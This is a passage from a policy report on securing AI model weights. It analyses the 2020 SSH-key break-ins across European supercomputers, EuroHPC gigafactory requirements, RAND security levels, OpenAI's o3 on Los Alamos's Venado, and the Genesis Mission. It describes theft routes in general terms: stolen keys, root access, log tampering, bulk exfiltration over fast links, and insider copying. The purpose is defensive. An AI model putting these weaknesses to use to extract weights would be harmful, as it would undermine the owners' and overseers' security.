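Both studies deal with weights leaving over the network from servers that answer users. Brown and colleagues exclude attackers who can plug a portable drive into a machine, and Rinberg and colleagues exclude physical theft and copying through a developer's laptop. Neither study covers the clusters that train models, where large transfers are routine and a strict limit on them could stop the training.

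To stop people from carrying data out of the building, Greenblatt suggests a data centre with a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and staff who work in groups of five and watch one another. He also points out that intruders could secretly run the model on the hacked servers without removing the weights. Egress limits would not prevent that, because the intruders might need to take out only a few pages of text.

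Backups are another weak point. Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker could copy an encrypted backup from a less protected system and would then need to steal only the key from the main system. An encryption key is often 32 bytes long, so no practical egress limit would stop it from leaving. A programme has to protect its keys in other ways, such as keeping them in hardware security modules.

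## Europe's shared supercomputers: the 2020 break-ins and the new AI factories

In May 2020 an intruder used stolen logins to move from one European supercomputing centre to the next. At least a dozen organisations in Britain, Germany and Switzerland reported break-ins that forced them to disable systems, according to Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks*. No model weights were at stake, so the case is only an analogy for weight theft, but it is useful because the centres belonged to separate institutions and the intruder moved between them through their shared users. The EU is now joining a new set of AI supercomputers into a federated network. Its published rules show how it plans to protect them, but not how well the protection will work.

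### How stolen keys opened several machines

Researchers usually work on a supercomputer from their own computers through SSH, software that opens an encrypted connection to a distant machine. To avoid typing a password for every connection, many of them use SSH keys. A key is a pair of linked files, one public and one private. The user puts the public file on each machine they want to use and keeps the private file. Anyone with the private file can then log in to those machines, unless the user has protected it with a passphrase. The passphrase is optional, and without one a thief only has to copy the file.

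James Davenport, who led the University of Bath's response to the attack, explains in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026) why stolen keys were so useful. Britain had about 40 university supercomputers, about six regional ones and one national one, ARCHER in Edinburgh. Researchers started on their university's machine and moved up to the regional and national ones, and heavy users had accounts on as many machines as they could get. Once inside an account, an intruder could look for the next target in two ordinary files. One lists the machines the user has connected to, and the other can include the username and key to use for each.

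Administrators could do little about this on their own. They could see the public key on their machine, but they could not check whether the private key had a passphrase or which computer it was on. Furnass (2020) told University of Sheffield users in *Securely accessing remote Linux machines* that the attackers had apparently obtained unencrypted private keys from compromised computers.

A few careless users are enough to connect two centres in this way. Bath's supercomputer, Balena, had 400 users. If each user independently had a 1% chance of leaving an unprotected key to another centre on Balena, the chance of at least one such key would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. If training cut each user's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one key would still be about 33%.

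### Twelve days at Bath

Edinburgh shut down ARCHER on Monday 11 May after finding that someone had exploited its login machines. Five systems in Germany went offline the same day, and the state of Baden-Württemberg named clusters in Stuttgart, Karlsruhe, Ulm and Tübingen. Later that week the list grew to include Jülich, Dresden, the Leibniz centre in Bavaria, Switzerland's national supercomputing centre and a cluster in Barcelona. Many of these machines had been running Covid-19 research.

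At 23:23 on that Monday, Bath's supercomputing manager, who was on paternity leave, forwarded an email about ARCHER to the system administrator, with a subject line that Davenport thought was weak. Staff began working on the problem together 14 hours later, at 13:36 the next day, and asked Davenport to take charge. Bath had no incident plan for its supercomputer and, because of the pandemic, no IT staff on campus. The university was also about to hold its first online examinations.

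That afternoon the university's IT security manager found one account with onward access to Balena. By early evening the administrator still saw no sign that the intruder had gained root access (full control of the machine). He or she nevertheless wanted to block outgoing connections so that nobody could use Balena to attack other centres, and Davenport approved this three minutes later. By 23:01 the team had concluded that the intruder had got into both Balena and the university's general Linux service.

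On Wednesday the administrator decided that the intruder had compromised Balena itself. At 15:27, 40 hours after the manager had forwarded the first warning, the administrator told users that Balena was offline. An intruder stealing a model through ten sites at once might need only a day, so a federated AI programme might have to disconnect its sites much faster than Bath disconnected one machine.

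Just before midnight, staff at the regional centres sent Bath a description of what to look for. At another site the intruder had left two hidden files, one that gave root access and one that was probably a toolkit for altering logs. The staff included digital fingerprints of both files, but warned that the intruder might have built the files separately on each machine, which would change the fingerprints. Davenport told his team not to bother with the fingerprints, because no legitimate user would have a file with that name that gave root access.

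Root access would be the most serious part of the attack for anyone storing weights, because an intruder who has it can usually read every file on the machine and edit the logs of what they did. A week after the first alarm, Davenport could only tell a senior colleague that there was no evidence either way about whether the intruder had taken anything. Bath could accept that uncertainty because its policy was to keep no sensitive data on Balena. A laboratory with an unpublished model on the same machine would have had to assume that the intruder had copied the weights. The laboratory could reduce this uncertainty by sending its logs to a separate system that the supercomputer's root account can't alter.

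The university's single sign-on made the recovery harder. People used the same password for Balena, email and most other services, so a program that recorded passwords on a machine with 400 users could have given the intruder access to many other systems. Bath made everyone who had been active on Balena between 3 and 15 May change their main password. Standard practice would have been to require this of all 25,000 users, but Davenport decided against it with examinations starting on the Monday. The decision was reasonable given what he knew, though the intruder could in principle have moved into the general accounts by then.

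Balena came back into service on 22 May after nine days offline.

### The slow spread of warnings

The German centres knew about the attack before the British ones, but the warning reached Britain indirectly. Staff at Jülich told the German branch of Cray, the company that had built many of the machines. The German branch told the British branch, which told ARCHER. By 19 May Davenport thought that the intruder had probably entered Britain through ARCHER.

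Information also spread unevenly within Britain. The regional centres kept much of what they knew to themselves. Bath heard it because its manager also worked with Isambard, one of the regional machines, and Davenport thinks universities without such a connection were much worse off. On the Wednesday he found that a filter had been marking emails about the incident as spam. A message from the National Cyber Security Centre went first to the response team for higher education and then to a mailing list for supercomputing staff. Bath's IT security manager was not on the list, so Davenport forwarded it to him. The news reached the university's director of technology but not its chief executive, who was "pretty angry".

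None of these failures required a clever attacker. A federated programme could avoid most of them by keeping a list of contacts at every site who can be phoned at any hour, and by agreeing on a channel that doesn't depend on the systems under attack. It would also need to decide in advance who may disconnect a site on suspicion alone. Bath lost much of a day partly because its staff wanted evidence about their own machine before switching it off, which is understandable when hundreds of people are using it.

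Since then, the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, has required the organisations it covers to send an early warning to national authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. This is better than relying on a chain of suppliers, but the authorities still have to pass the warning to the other sites, and an attacker with a stolen login that works at all of them could get in before it arrives.

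### An unknown exploit and a doubtful motive

The intruder got into ordinary accounts with stolen keys, but these don't explain how they gained root access. According to the British security company Cado, they used CVE-2019-15666, a Linux flaw that had been listed in the public catalogue the previous year. Davenport disagrees, writing six years later that people without access to classified information still don't know how the attack worked, and that it seems to have been a "zero-day", a flaw for which no fix yet existed.

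If Cado is right, installing updates could have kept the intruder from taking over the centres' machines. There is weak evidence for this from Bath, where the intruder also reached the general Linux service. Its software was up to date, and the IT security manager believed it was safe. But the intruder may not have tried to take over that service, or may have used different flaws at different centres.

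Balena ran an old operating system, Scientific Linux 6.9, and the company that had assembled the machine had gone into liquidation. Jobs could run for a week, so staff needed at least a week to empty the machine before updating it, and they did this about once a year. During the incident they tried to rebuild it with version 6.10 but had trouble with the file system. They returned to an updated 6.9 without knowing whether either version would keep the intruder out.

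AI training creates the same temptation to put off updates, because a large run can last for months and operators are reluctant to interrupt it. Bath's next supercomputer has two sets of head nodes, the machines users log in to, so staff can update one set while the other stays in use. An attack from another site would normally arrive through the login machines. An AI cluster could update them in the same way, even if staff left the training machines alone until the run ended.

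The motive is also uncertain. The response team of EGI, a European network of research computing centres, said the intruder was using the processors to mine cryptocurrency and was "hopping from one victim to another". Cado found software for mining Monero. Davenport and some of his colleagues doubted the explanation at the time and thought the mining might be camouflage. At Bath they found signs that the intruder was preparing for something, but not what it was. Mining is the more likely motive at the sites where the software was found, because the software is real evidence and theft of computing time is an ordinary crime. But a spy with the same access could have copied research data, or model weights if there had been any.

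### New logins since 2020

Some centres reacted within days. Sheffield limited SSH key logins on one of its clusters to connections from the campus or through its virtual private network. Isambard's staff found no evidence that the intruder had got in, but they still scrambled passwords on part of the system and made users replace their keys.

A more lasting remedy was to ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record a meeting two weeks after the attack, where 28 people who support British research computing discussed whether this was excessive. It could get in the way of research, because automated programs open many connections and can't type a code each time. The argument in favour was that it would limit an attacker's movement between centres where the same researchers have accounts, and US facilities already used it widely.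 The notes also list several alternatives, including SSH certificates, which expire.

EuroHPC is the joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy and share supercomputers. In April 2026 it opened the EuroHPC Federation Platform, a common entry point to several of these machines (EuroHPC JU, *First release of the EuroHPC Federation Platform*, 2026). The platform relies on MyAccessID, a login service for European research, and issues short-lived certificates for direct access to the machines, according to *MyEFP* (Lanzanova, 2026).

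A login works roughly as follows, going by the description from GÉANT, the association of European research networks that runs MyAccessID:

1. The user logs in through their university or another approved identity provider.
2. The user's computer receives a temporary token linked to their identity and sends it to a certificate service.
3. The service checks the token and the user's rights, and issues a short-lived SSH certificate.
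4. The supercomputer checks that the certificate is valid and comes from a service it trusts, then matches the user to a local account.

This would have made the 2020 attack considerably harder. An intruder who copied every login file on a cluster and came back a week later could still use the old kind of key on every machine that had its public half, but certificates that last a day would have expired. The platform also checks identities more carefully. *EFP Account*, a set of instructions from the Czech national centre IT4Innovations, tells users to verify themselves with a passport before linking their platform account to a local one. If an account looks suspicious, the operators of the common service could stop issuing certificates to it without first finding its keys at every centre.

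A shared login also gives a successful thief access to more systems. In 2020 a stolen key worked only where its owner had installed it. Under the plan described by LUMI, the shared supercomputer in Finland, the new platform would let users manage all their EuroHPC allocations from a single dashboard. Someone who takes over a researcher's university account, or their laptop while they are logged in, could therefore get into every system the researcher is allowed to use. The certificate service is an even better target, because whoever controls it could try to issue certificates in anyone's name. According to WAYF, the Danish login federation that developed the software, the service keeps its signing keys in special hardware. That makes the keys very hard to copy, but an intruder who controlled the service might still get the hardware to sign false certificates.

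The new system is probably a clear improvement against criminals who collect old keys. It is less clear that it helps against a state, which could spend months attacking the one service that every centre trusts. A centre can limit the damage by requiring a separate account, instead of the shared login, for machines that hold unpublished weights. It would also have to stop accepting old keys, because an intruder could otherwise use one to bypass the certificates.

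### AI factories and gigafactories

EuroHPC has deployed 12 supercomputers and oversees 19 "AI factories" and 13 "antennas", according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). An AI factory combines a supercomputer suited to AI with data, training and support for researchers and companies. An antenna is a smaller centre that helps local users and connects them to the network. The slides *High-Performance Computing* (2026) describe plans for 15 new AI supercomputers and one major upgrade, with about 25,000 advanced chips at each of the largest factories. The factories and antennas will form a federated network that users can access across borders.

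The gigafactories would be several times larger. EuroHPC plans up to seven, in two sizes, and measures their capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The requirements come from EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), and the deadlines from a November update by EuroHPC JU:

| | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Projects planned | 4 | 3 |
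| Minimum capacity at first | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum capacity after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Most the EU would pay per project | €500 million | €1 billion |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

Most of the EU's share depends on a budget that it has not yet adopted. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that participating countries must at least match what the EU pays, bringing the possible public total to €10 billion, and that 18 of them have signed the purchasing agreement. The public money buys computing time, while private consortia have to finance and build the sites. In July, EuroHPC expected to select the winners in early 2027, with operations starting within 18 months, but it has since given bidders for the medium sites almost three more months.

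These sites will almost certainly hold weights that need protecting, because companies and researchers will train and adapt models there. EuroHPC also wants to use 40 to 50% of the first public computing time for ready-made services, including open or commercial models already hosted on site. If a developer supplied the same closed model to all seven gigafactories, there would be at least seven more copies to guard.

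A single gigafactory can also have several sites, even in different countries. EuroHPC requires these sites to share one governance structure and expects them to work as one technical system, with a smaller site perhaps serving as a backup. Such a gigafactory would be close to an integrated stack spread across several jurisdictions. The wider network of factories and gigafactories would be federated, with many separate operators.

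### What the EU requires of the new sites

The legal basis is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which extended EuroHPC's remit to gigafactories in January. In a note on the draft, the Council highlighted stronger safeguards on consortium members from countries outside EuroHPC. The regulation also keeps "high-risk vendors" out of the gigafactories' supply chains, according to *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026), a summary by the European think tank Open Future.

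The call for tenders is much more detailed. A gigafactory must be certified under ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, or have a dated plan for certification. Bidders also have to show how they will comply with NIS2, separate training traffic from storage and management traffic, and screen everyone who asks for access. Staff of the site's host or its EU-controlled coordinator must run the core systems from within the EU, and the operator may not subcontract that work to companies outside the EU.

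Many of these rules are meant to stop foreign governments from using their own laws to obtain data, which is a real risk if an American cloud company operates the site. Those rules would not have stopped the 2020 intruder, who used stolen keys. EuroHPC's most useful requirement against a similar attack is that bidders offer options for separate high-security environments, such as isolated zones with their own identity system, encryption keys and monitoring. If an operator builds such a zone properly, someone who steals a login for the federated platform can't use it to get in.

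EuroHPC will score these environments together with the rest of the security plan and the quality of user support. This combined category is worth up to 15 of the 100 technical points, as many as the site's speed in standard AI tests. Technical points make up 40% of the quality score, so the category is worth at most 6% of it. Supply chain security is worth another 3.2%, and security also counts towards the overall design. A bid needs at least nine of the combined category's 15 points to stay in the competition, so a bidder with excellent user support could apparently reach nine with fairly mediocre security.

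The rules also leave room for large outside customers to run their own part of a site. Global cloud companies may keep operational control of the capacity they rent, and EuroHPC's sovereignty conditions may not apply to their services. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) criticises this as being in tension with the programme's aim of reducing dependence on such companies, though it notes that infrastructure safeguards and user screening would still apply. For weights, the main consequence is that a building would have two operators with separate administrators. This could be safe if they shared only power and cooling, but if they also shared networks or storage, each would depend on the other's security.

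EuroHPC's minimum requirements for gigafactories do not include the ability to handle classified information. Gigafactories may still take on sensitive work, such as defence-related research, with extra safeguards. A government that wants to train a model on classified records would therefore need either a gigafactory that exceeds the minimum requirements or a different facility.

The sites also need very fast connections. EuroHPC suggests 5 to 10 terabits per second from the first day, with plans to increase this quickly. At 5 terabits per second, a two-terabyte model would take 3.2 seconds to transfer. An intruder would not get the whole connection, but with 1% of it could transfer the model in just over five minutes. The ordinary parts of a gigafactory need that capacity to serve customers, but any part that holds valuable weights needs a separate and much slower external connection.

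### The case for one high-security site

*Future-Proofing EU AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, proposes that security vary between sites. Work of low or medium sensitivity would require RAND's security levels SL2 to SL3, which would be enough against most commercial and research threats. At least one gigafactory would do only highly sensitive work and would have SL4 to SL5 security to defend against the most capable states. Its hardware would also produce cryptographic evidence of which software and models it was running.

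This division makes sense economically. A university that plans to publish its model gains little from an isolated building, and forcing every site to meet SL5 would make all of them slow and expensive. Europe probably has few vetted staff, and one well-guarded site would let it concentrate them. The Future Society adds that developers and governments increasingly make access to advanced models conditional on strong security, citing Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview as an example.

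The lower range is too broad for unpublished weights, however, because SL2 does not protect against insiders. A company with a valuable model would want at least SL3, as would a ministry that had adapted a public model to confidential records. SL2 is adequate mainly for models whose owners would not mind much if the weights became public.

The proposal would also protect Europe's own models more than closed American ones, at least until American developers improve their security. A closed American model would be little safer at a European SL5 site, because a state could still attack the developer's own copy. A model trained by a European laboratory at the site would get the full benefit if the laboratory kept every copy there.

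The same Future Society memo calls for gigafactories to be interoperable, partly so that one model could be trained across several of them, perhaps over a high-capacity loop of optical fibre. Such joint training conflicts with the purpose of the high-security site, because every site in ordinary distributed training has to process at least some of the weights, and often a full copy. If the SL5 site trained a model jointly with an SL3 site that held a full copy, an attacker could steal the model from the SL3 site.

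The connection would also break the rules for the higher levels. RAND's example for SL4 limits the output of all connections to 5% of the weights' size per year, or 100 gigabytes for a two-terabyte model. In a simple form of joint training, the sites would exchange updates about as large as the model, so a single exchange would use up 20 years' allowance. Newer methods send much less data, but they would have to reduce it enormously to stay within the limit. The draft SL5 standard would also rule out the connection unless every site met the whole standard.

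Europe still has a strong reason to want joint training. The Future Society expects that by 2027 or 2028 the largest foreign data centres could each have around five million H100 equivalents, about 50 times as many as a gigafactory with 100,000. But joining the sites would not close that gap. At their minimum expanded size, all seven gigafactories together would have 600,000 H100 equivalents, or 12% of the capacity of one such foreign centre. Some laboratories would find the combined capacity very useful, but it is a modest gain for giving up the isolation of the most sensitive site.

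Other kinds of interoperability conflict much less with security. The memo's two technical priorities are chips that handle the same number formats and networking equipment built on open standards. A laboratory could then develop its software at an AI factory, carry it to the high-security site and run it there with few changes, with no permanent connection between the two. The secure site would have to check everything brought in for malicious code. The laboratory would also have to start the sensitive training at the secure site, so that no early version of the model stayed at the factory.

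That requires someone to judge how sensitive a model will be before it exists. Developers sometimes find only after training that a model is unusually good at hacking, for example, and by then its checkpoints may already be on an SL3 site and in that site's backups. EuroHPC could require large training projects to estimate their models' abilities in advance and test them at intervals. Training would have to move to the secure site once a model passed a set threshold, though some models would still cross it between tests.

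Funding is a further obstacle. EuroHPC estimates that a gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion, mostly from private sources, and The Future Society itself recommends that operators sell spare capacity cheaply to many kinds of customer. A site at SL4 or SL5 could hardly do that, because even at SL3, machines that hold weights may not serve other organisations. Governments would have to pay for capacity that sometimes stood idle, or find enough sensitive work to fill it.

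EuroHPC already encourages isolated zones within ordinary gigafactories, and one of these would be cheaper than a dedicated site. It could hold a few thousand chips and leave the rest of the site free for commercial customers. But it would share a building, and probably maintenance staff and suppliers, with less secure tenants, so it would be hard to bring up to SL5. It would also be too small to train the largest models. It seems a reasonable place to run a closed model for several ministries, or to adapt an open one to confidential data. A dedicated site would be worth the expense only if Europe expects to train a model that a leading state would try hard to steal.

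The choice is fairly urgent because secure construction is hard to add later. Bids for the large gigafactories closed on 3 December 2026, and building could start in 2027. If European governments want one of the seven to reach SL4 or SL5, they would do best to agree on the extra requirements and who will pay for them before the winning consortium starts building.

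## The US national laboratories: Venado and the Genesis Mission

The US Department of Energy oversees 17 national laboratories, which do both open science and nuclear weapons research. They now use AI under two very different arrangements. In 2025 OpenAI put a copy of a closed model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that runs on a classified network. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered that November, is connecting the computers and data of all 17 laboratories to those of companies, universities and other agencies.

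The evidence about how the two arrangements work is direct and comes mostly from the government, OpenAI and one reporter's visit. Neither is publicly known to have lost any weights, so any judgement about which is safer rests on argument.

### Briefcases at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on Venado. Scientists at the three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) would share it. That May an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Because a courier carried the weights, Venado did not need a connection to OpenAI's network to receive them. The article does not mention encryption, but encrypting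 the disks and sending the key separately would have prevented anyone who stole a briefcase from reading the weights.

Accounts differ on when Venado joined the classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), published in May, described the move as under way. On 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved earlier in the year and was running o3. Vox puts the move in August. If Vox is right, the weights were on the machine for about three months before it joined the secure network, while scientists used it for a wide range of research. The laboratory may have guarded the weights well during that time, but moving the machine to a safer network would not secure any copies taken earlier.

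The government's copy of the weights is held by a contractor, Triad National Security, which manages Los Alamos for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) says that the company will work with Microsoft on the project and that OpenAI researchers with security clearances will advise on safety. It does not say who at the laboratory can read the weight files, whether OpenAI can inspect the access logs, or who must delete the copy when the arrangement ends. Any government that hosts a closed model should settle those points in its contract.

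OpenAI kept more control in its 2026 agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network. It provides them only through the cloud, runs its own safety software and keeps engineers with security clearances involved, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*. It also refuses to put models on "edge devices", such as computers carried in vehicles or drones. OpenAI said it was concerned about autonomous weapons, but the refusal also helps to protect the weights, because an enemy could capture a device and copy them.

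A cloud arrangement makes it easier for the developer to update the model and notice misuse. A laboratory with its own isolated machine depends less on a cloud company's staff and network, but the developer probably sees less of what happens to the copy of the model there. Since May 2024, Sandia has used a third arrangement for sensitive but unclassified questions. Sandia Lab News describes it as a separate version of ChatGPT in the laboratory's own section of Microsoft's Azure cloud.

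### What isolation protects against

Los Alamos's computers have no connection to the wider internet, according to Vox. Scientists type questions on their desktop computers, much as they would with an ordinary chatbot. People at Los Alamos, Sandia and Livermore all use Venado, so the isolated system extends well beyond one building. Sandia is in nearby Albuquerque, and Livermore is near San Francisco.

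Isolation mainly defends against remote attacks, and RAND's experts thought it would usually stop an ordinary state operation. Los Alamos isolated Venado so that it could use the machine for weapons research rather than to protect OpenAI's weights, which benefit from precautions meant for nuclear secrets.

Those precautions help much less against an insider. An administrator who can read the storage system may be able to copy the weights onto a portable drive, but would then need to get the drive out of the building. Staff with access to classified systems need security clearances, but Edward Snowden had one when he copied a huge number of files from the US National Security Agency. Searches at the exits and a rule that two people must be present would make such a theft harder. Los Alamos already keeps some especially sensitive nuclear data on physical media instead of on an accessible network,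 and could store backups of weights the same way.

Updates are a second weakness. Someone has to carry every new model and software patch into an isolated system, and each delivery could bring in malicious code, as happened with Stuxnet. If the laboratory updates less often to reduce that risk, known flaws stay unpatched for longer and its model becomes outdated. OpenAI has released much stronger models since o3, but running one on Venado would require another delivery, which would create another copy to guard and leave an old one to erase.

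The old copy of the weights is harder to get rid of than a file on an ordinary server. Storage that has held classified data normally has to stay under government control until someone destroys it, so OpenAI probably can't collect its disks. Vox reports that a supercomputer at Los Alamos now lasts about three to five years. Venado dates from 2024, so the laboratory may have to dispose of the machine's storage by 2029.

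Isolating the copy at Los Alamos also does nothing to protect OpenAI's original. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI has a 5% chance per year of losing a model's weights and Los Alamos has a 0.5% chance, independently. The chance of losing at least one copy is 1 − 0.95 × 0.995, or about 5.5%. Perfect security at Los Alamos would reduce this only to 5%, while halving OpenAI's risk would reduce it to about 3%.

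By contrast, if a model exists only on the classified network, such as one that the laboratories have trained further on weapons data, the risk is 0.5%, and the laboratories control all of it. Isolation is therefore most valuable for weights that the government creates itself.

Moving Venado also cut off several unclassified research projects. This is one reason why Los Alamos planned two more AI supercomputers for the summer of 2026, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive work. Using separate machines is probably the most reliable way to keep the two kinds of work apart, but a supercomputer can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

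### One model trained at three laboratories

The three weapons laboratories have also built a prototype model of their own by a method called federated learning. Each laboratory has data that it cannot easily share, so the data stays where it is and the weights travel. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes the process:

1. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data.
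2. The laboratories exchange their updated weights through NVFlare, a free program from Nvidia.
3. The software averages the three sets into one.
4. Each laboratory receives the averaged weights and starts the next round.

If the three laboratories count equally, the new weights are:

W = (W₁ + W₂ + W₃) / 3

This protects the data better than sending all of it to one site, but it does less to protect the weights. After every round, all three laboratories have the full model, so a thief needs to break into only one. The averaged model has also learned from the data from all three. Language models sometimes memorise passages of their training text, so a thief who took the weights from one laboratory might recover secret data belonging to the other two.

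The exchanges are also large. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly three times what RAND would let out of an SL5 network in a month. The laboratories could stay within the limit by treating all three sites as one isolated network, since it applies only to data that leaves the network, but every site would then have to meet the same standard.

The laboratories set out their rules for managing data and transferring weights in advance, in a single memorandum that their computing executives agreed to. Many fragmented programmes could easily do the same. The NNSA wants to use the training method repeatedly on classified data, and the memorandum will matter more as the models become more valuable.

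### The Genesis Mission's platform

The Genesis Mission applies AI to scientific research on a much larger scale. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) compares its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project and directs the Secretary of Energy to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that combines the laboratories' supercomputers with cloud systems, scientific datasets, AI models and automated experiments.

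The Genesis Mission has grown quickly. In July 2026 it expanded to 20 federal agencies, including the Department of Defense, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission*. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reported that by November the mission had 297 projects involving more than 70 institutions, and that partners had contributed $2.5 billion in computing and technology. Some of the work is sensitive. Scientific American counted seven challenges on nuclear weapons and national security among the mission's first 26.

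Official descriptions of the platform are inconsistent. The executive order calls it "integrated", and the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* calls it a "single, coordinated" system. The department's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, describes "a federated and secure ecosystem". "Federated" is the most accurate, because the laboratories and companies still run their own machines but will exchange jobs, models and data.

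The executive order contains four main security provisions:

- The platform must meet the applicable rules on classified information, suppliers and federal cybersecurity.
- The plan for adding outside datasets must include security measures suited to the risk.
- Outside collaborators must follow "uniform and stringent" rules for access to data, models and computers.
- The department must apply the highest standards when it vets and authorises users.

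The third provision is especially useful because a common rule could raise the standard at the least secure partners. But the order is less strict with the government's own agencies, which are only to be "encouraged" to take suitable precautions. Other federal security laws still bind these agencies, though some may apply those laws more carefully than others. Any such differences matter more now that 20 agencies are taking part. In 2020, an intruder used stolen logins to move between European supercomputing centres that each had their own security staff.

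The order does not mention model weights by name. It covers "models", which presumably include them, but an official could comply with most of its provisions by protecting datasets and user accounts. It also sets no limit on the number of copies or on how much data may leave a system.

### Keeping sensitive models apart

The infrastructure fact sheet lists open, restricted and classified environments. The team responsible has to secure data and models "at different classification levels" and control access to experimental facilities. The fact sheet does not explain how the environments will be kept separate, including whether one login will give access to more than one of them or who may approve transfers between them.

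A sensible rule would let models and data move fairly freely to a more secure environment after a check for malicious code, but require a strict review before anything moved back. The laboratories would also have to classify a model at the level of the most sensitive data used to train it. If Sandia trained a public model on classified records, the resulting weights would be classified even though anyone could download the original.

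This is easy to get wrong in a programme that encourages people to reuse each other's models. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes a "secure, searchable repository" that catalogues all models and AI agents and helps people use them across the department and the NNSA. The planned models include leading commercial models adapted for the two organisations. Another part of the platform, the American Science Cloud, will host and distribute models and data, according to the department's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*.

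A catalogue could improve security by recording where every copy of a model is, who is responsible for it and when to delete it. But if the same system stores the weights, an intruder who takes it over could steal many models at once. Even a catalogue without the weights would show an intruder where to look. The department could reduce these risks by keeping a separate catalogue for each environment and storing sensitive weights on systems that the catalogue cannot access.

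Limits on outgoing data would have to apply to individual systems. The infrastructure team plans to serve "trillions of tokens per minute" to the department's scientists. At about four bytes of text per token, one trillion tokens per minute is four terabytes per minute, equal in size to two copies of a two-terabyte model. Much of that text would stay inside the platform, since AI agents will exchange a lot of it with each other, but a limit loose enough for the whole platform would still do almost nothing to slow a thief.

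Company participation adds more copies of the weights. According to the Department of Energy's *About the Genesis Mission*, members of the mission's consortium intend to contribute computing power, expertise and access to AI. MeriTalk reports that project teams typically keep ownership of their inventions, while the government receives the right to use them. If the department treats trained models the same way, a university, a company and a laboratory could each hold the weights of a model they built together. Under the executive order, the department must write standard agreements for sharing models, which could require partners to keep the weights in one place and use them remotely.

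### Publishing the weights

The department plans to publish the weights of some of the programme's models, so it does not need to keep them secret. On 7 August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) launched an initiative to produce open-weight models for science. The first is Genesis-Science-1, which the US company Arcee AI is developing. Reflection AI, another US company, agreed in May to supply open-weight models to the 17 laboratories, although it had not yet released a leading model, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

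The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives good practical reasons for wanting the weights. A laboratory can run the model on its own machines, adapt it to a specialised field and keep the same version for years, which makes it easier to repeat an old result. It also does not have to depend permanently on a company's service. Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, exaggerated when he told Axios that "you can't do scientific discovery on a closed model", since the weapons laboratories were already using o3 for research.

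Once the weights are public, every laboratory and university can have a copy without adding to the risk of theft. If the weights were stolen before publication, the department would mostly lose time, although the thief could get the model before anyone had finished testing whether it was safe to release.

An attacker could still replace a laboratory's copy of the model with one that gives subtly wrong answers. Publication makes this easier to detect, because the developer can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one parameter. Each laboratory can check its copy against the fingerprint, though this does not help if someone corrupted the model during training.

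Publication also makes the choice of training data more important. Arcee may use material from the laboratories only after the department has reviewed it for release, according to Arcee AI (2026). That is the right point for a check, because the department cannot undo publication. However, a reviewer who looks at one document at a time could miss that several individually harmless documents may reveal something sensitive when a model combines them.

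The timetable left little time to resolve such problems. In the first round, organisations had to apply by 14 August to contribute basic training data and, if selected, deliver it by 28 August. The Department of Energy planned to run five checks on each application in that time, including one on rights and handling. Applications contained only descriptions, so organisations handed over no scientific material before selection. Two weeks may be enough for data that is already public, but it seems very short for unpublished laboratory records.

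Any version that a laboratory trains on restricted data will still need protection. The department acknowledges that open weights do not remove the need for permissions, audit logs and restricted environments. It says each institution must design and enforce its own controls. It also says Genesis-Science-1 will not have "blanket access" to the department's systems, and that people will approve decisions about security and publication.

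The initiative therefore makes the programme safer mainly by reducing the number of models that need guarding. If most scientists can work with a public model, the department can reserve its isolated machines and cleared staff for the few models that have to stay secret. This works only if public models are good enough, because scientists will press for more copies of a closed model if it gives much better results. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand for o3 was immediately overwhelming and that he was surprised how fast people became dependent on it.

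### What Congress has required

Congress has addressed the protection of model weights more directly than the Genesis order does, but its requirements apply to the Pentagon. The annual defence law, enacted on 18 December 2025, contains several sections on AI security. The most relevant, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI systems that the department acquires. The framework explicitly covers model weights, and it addresses theft, accidental exposure, and risks from insiders and suppliers.

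Section 1513 requires protection proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could cause. Contractors would have to give the most capable systems security similar to that of "national security systems", the government's term for systems that handle intelligence, military command or classified information. This would be a large improvement for companies that reportedly meet SL3 at best.

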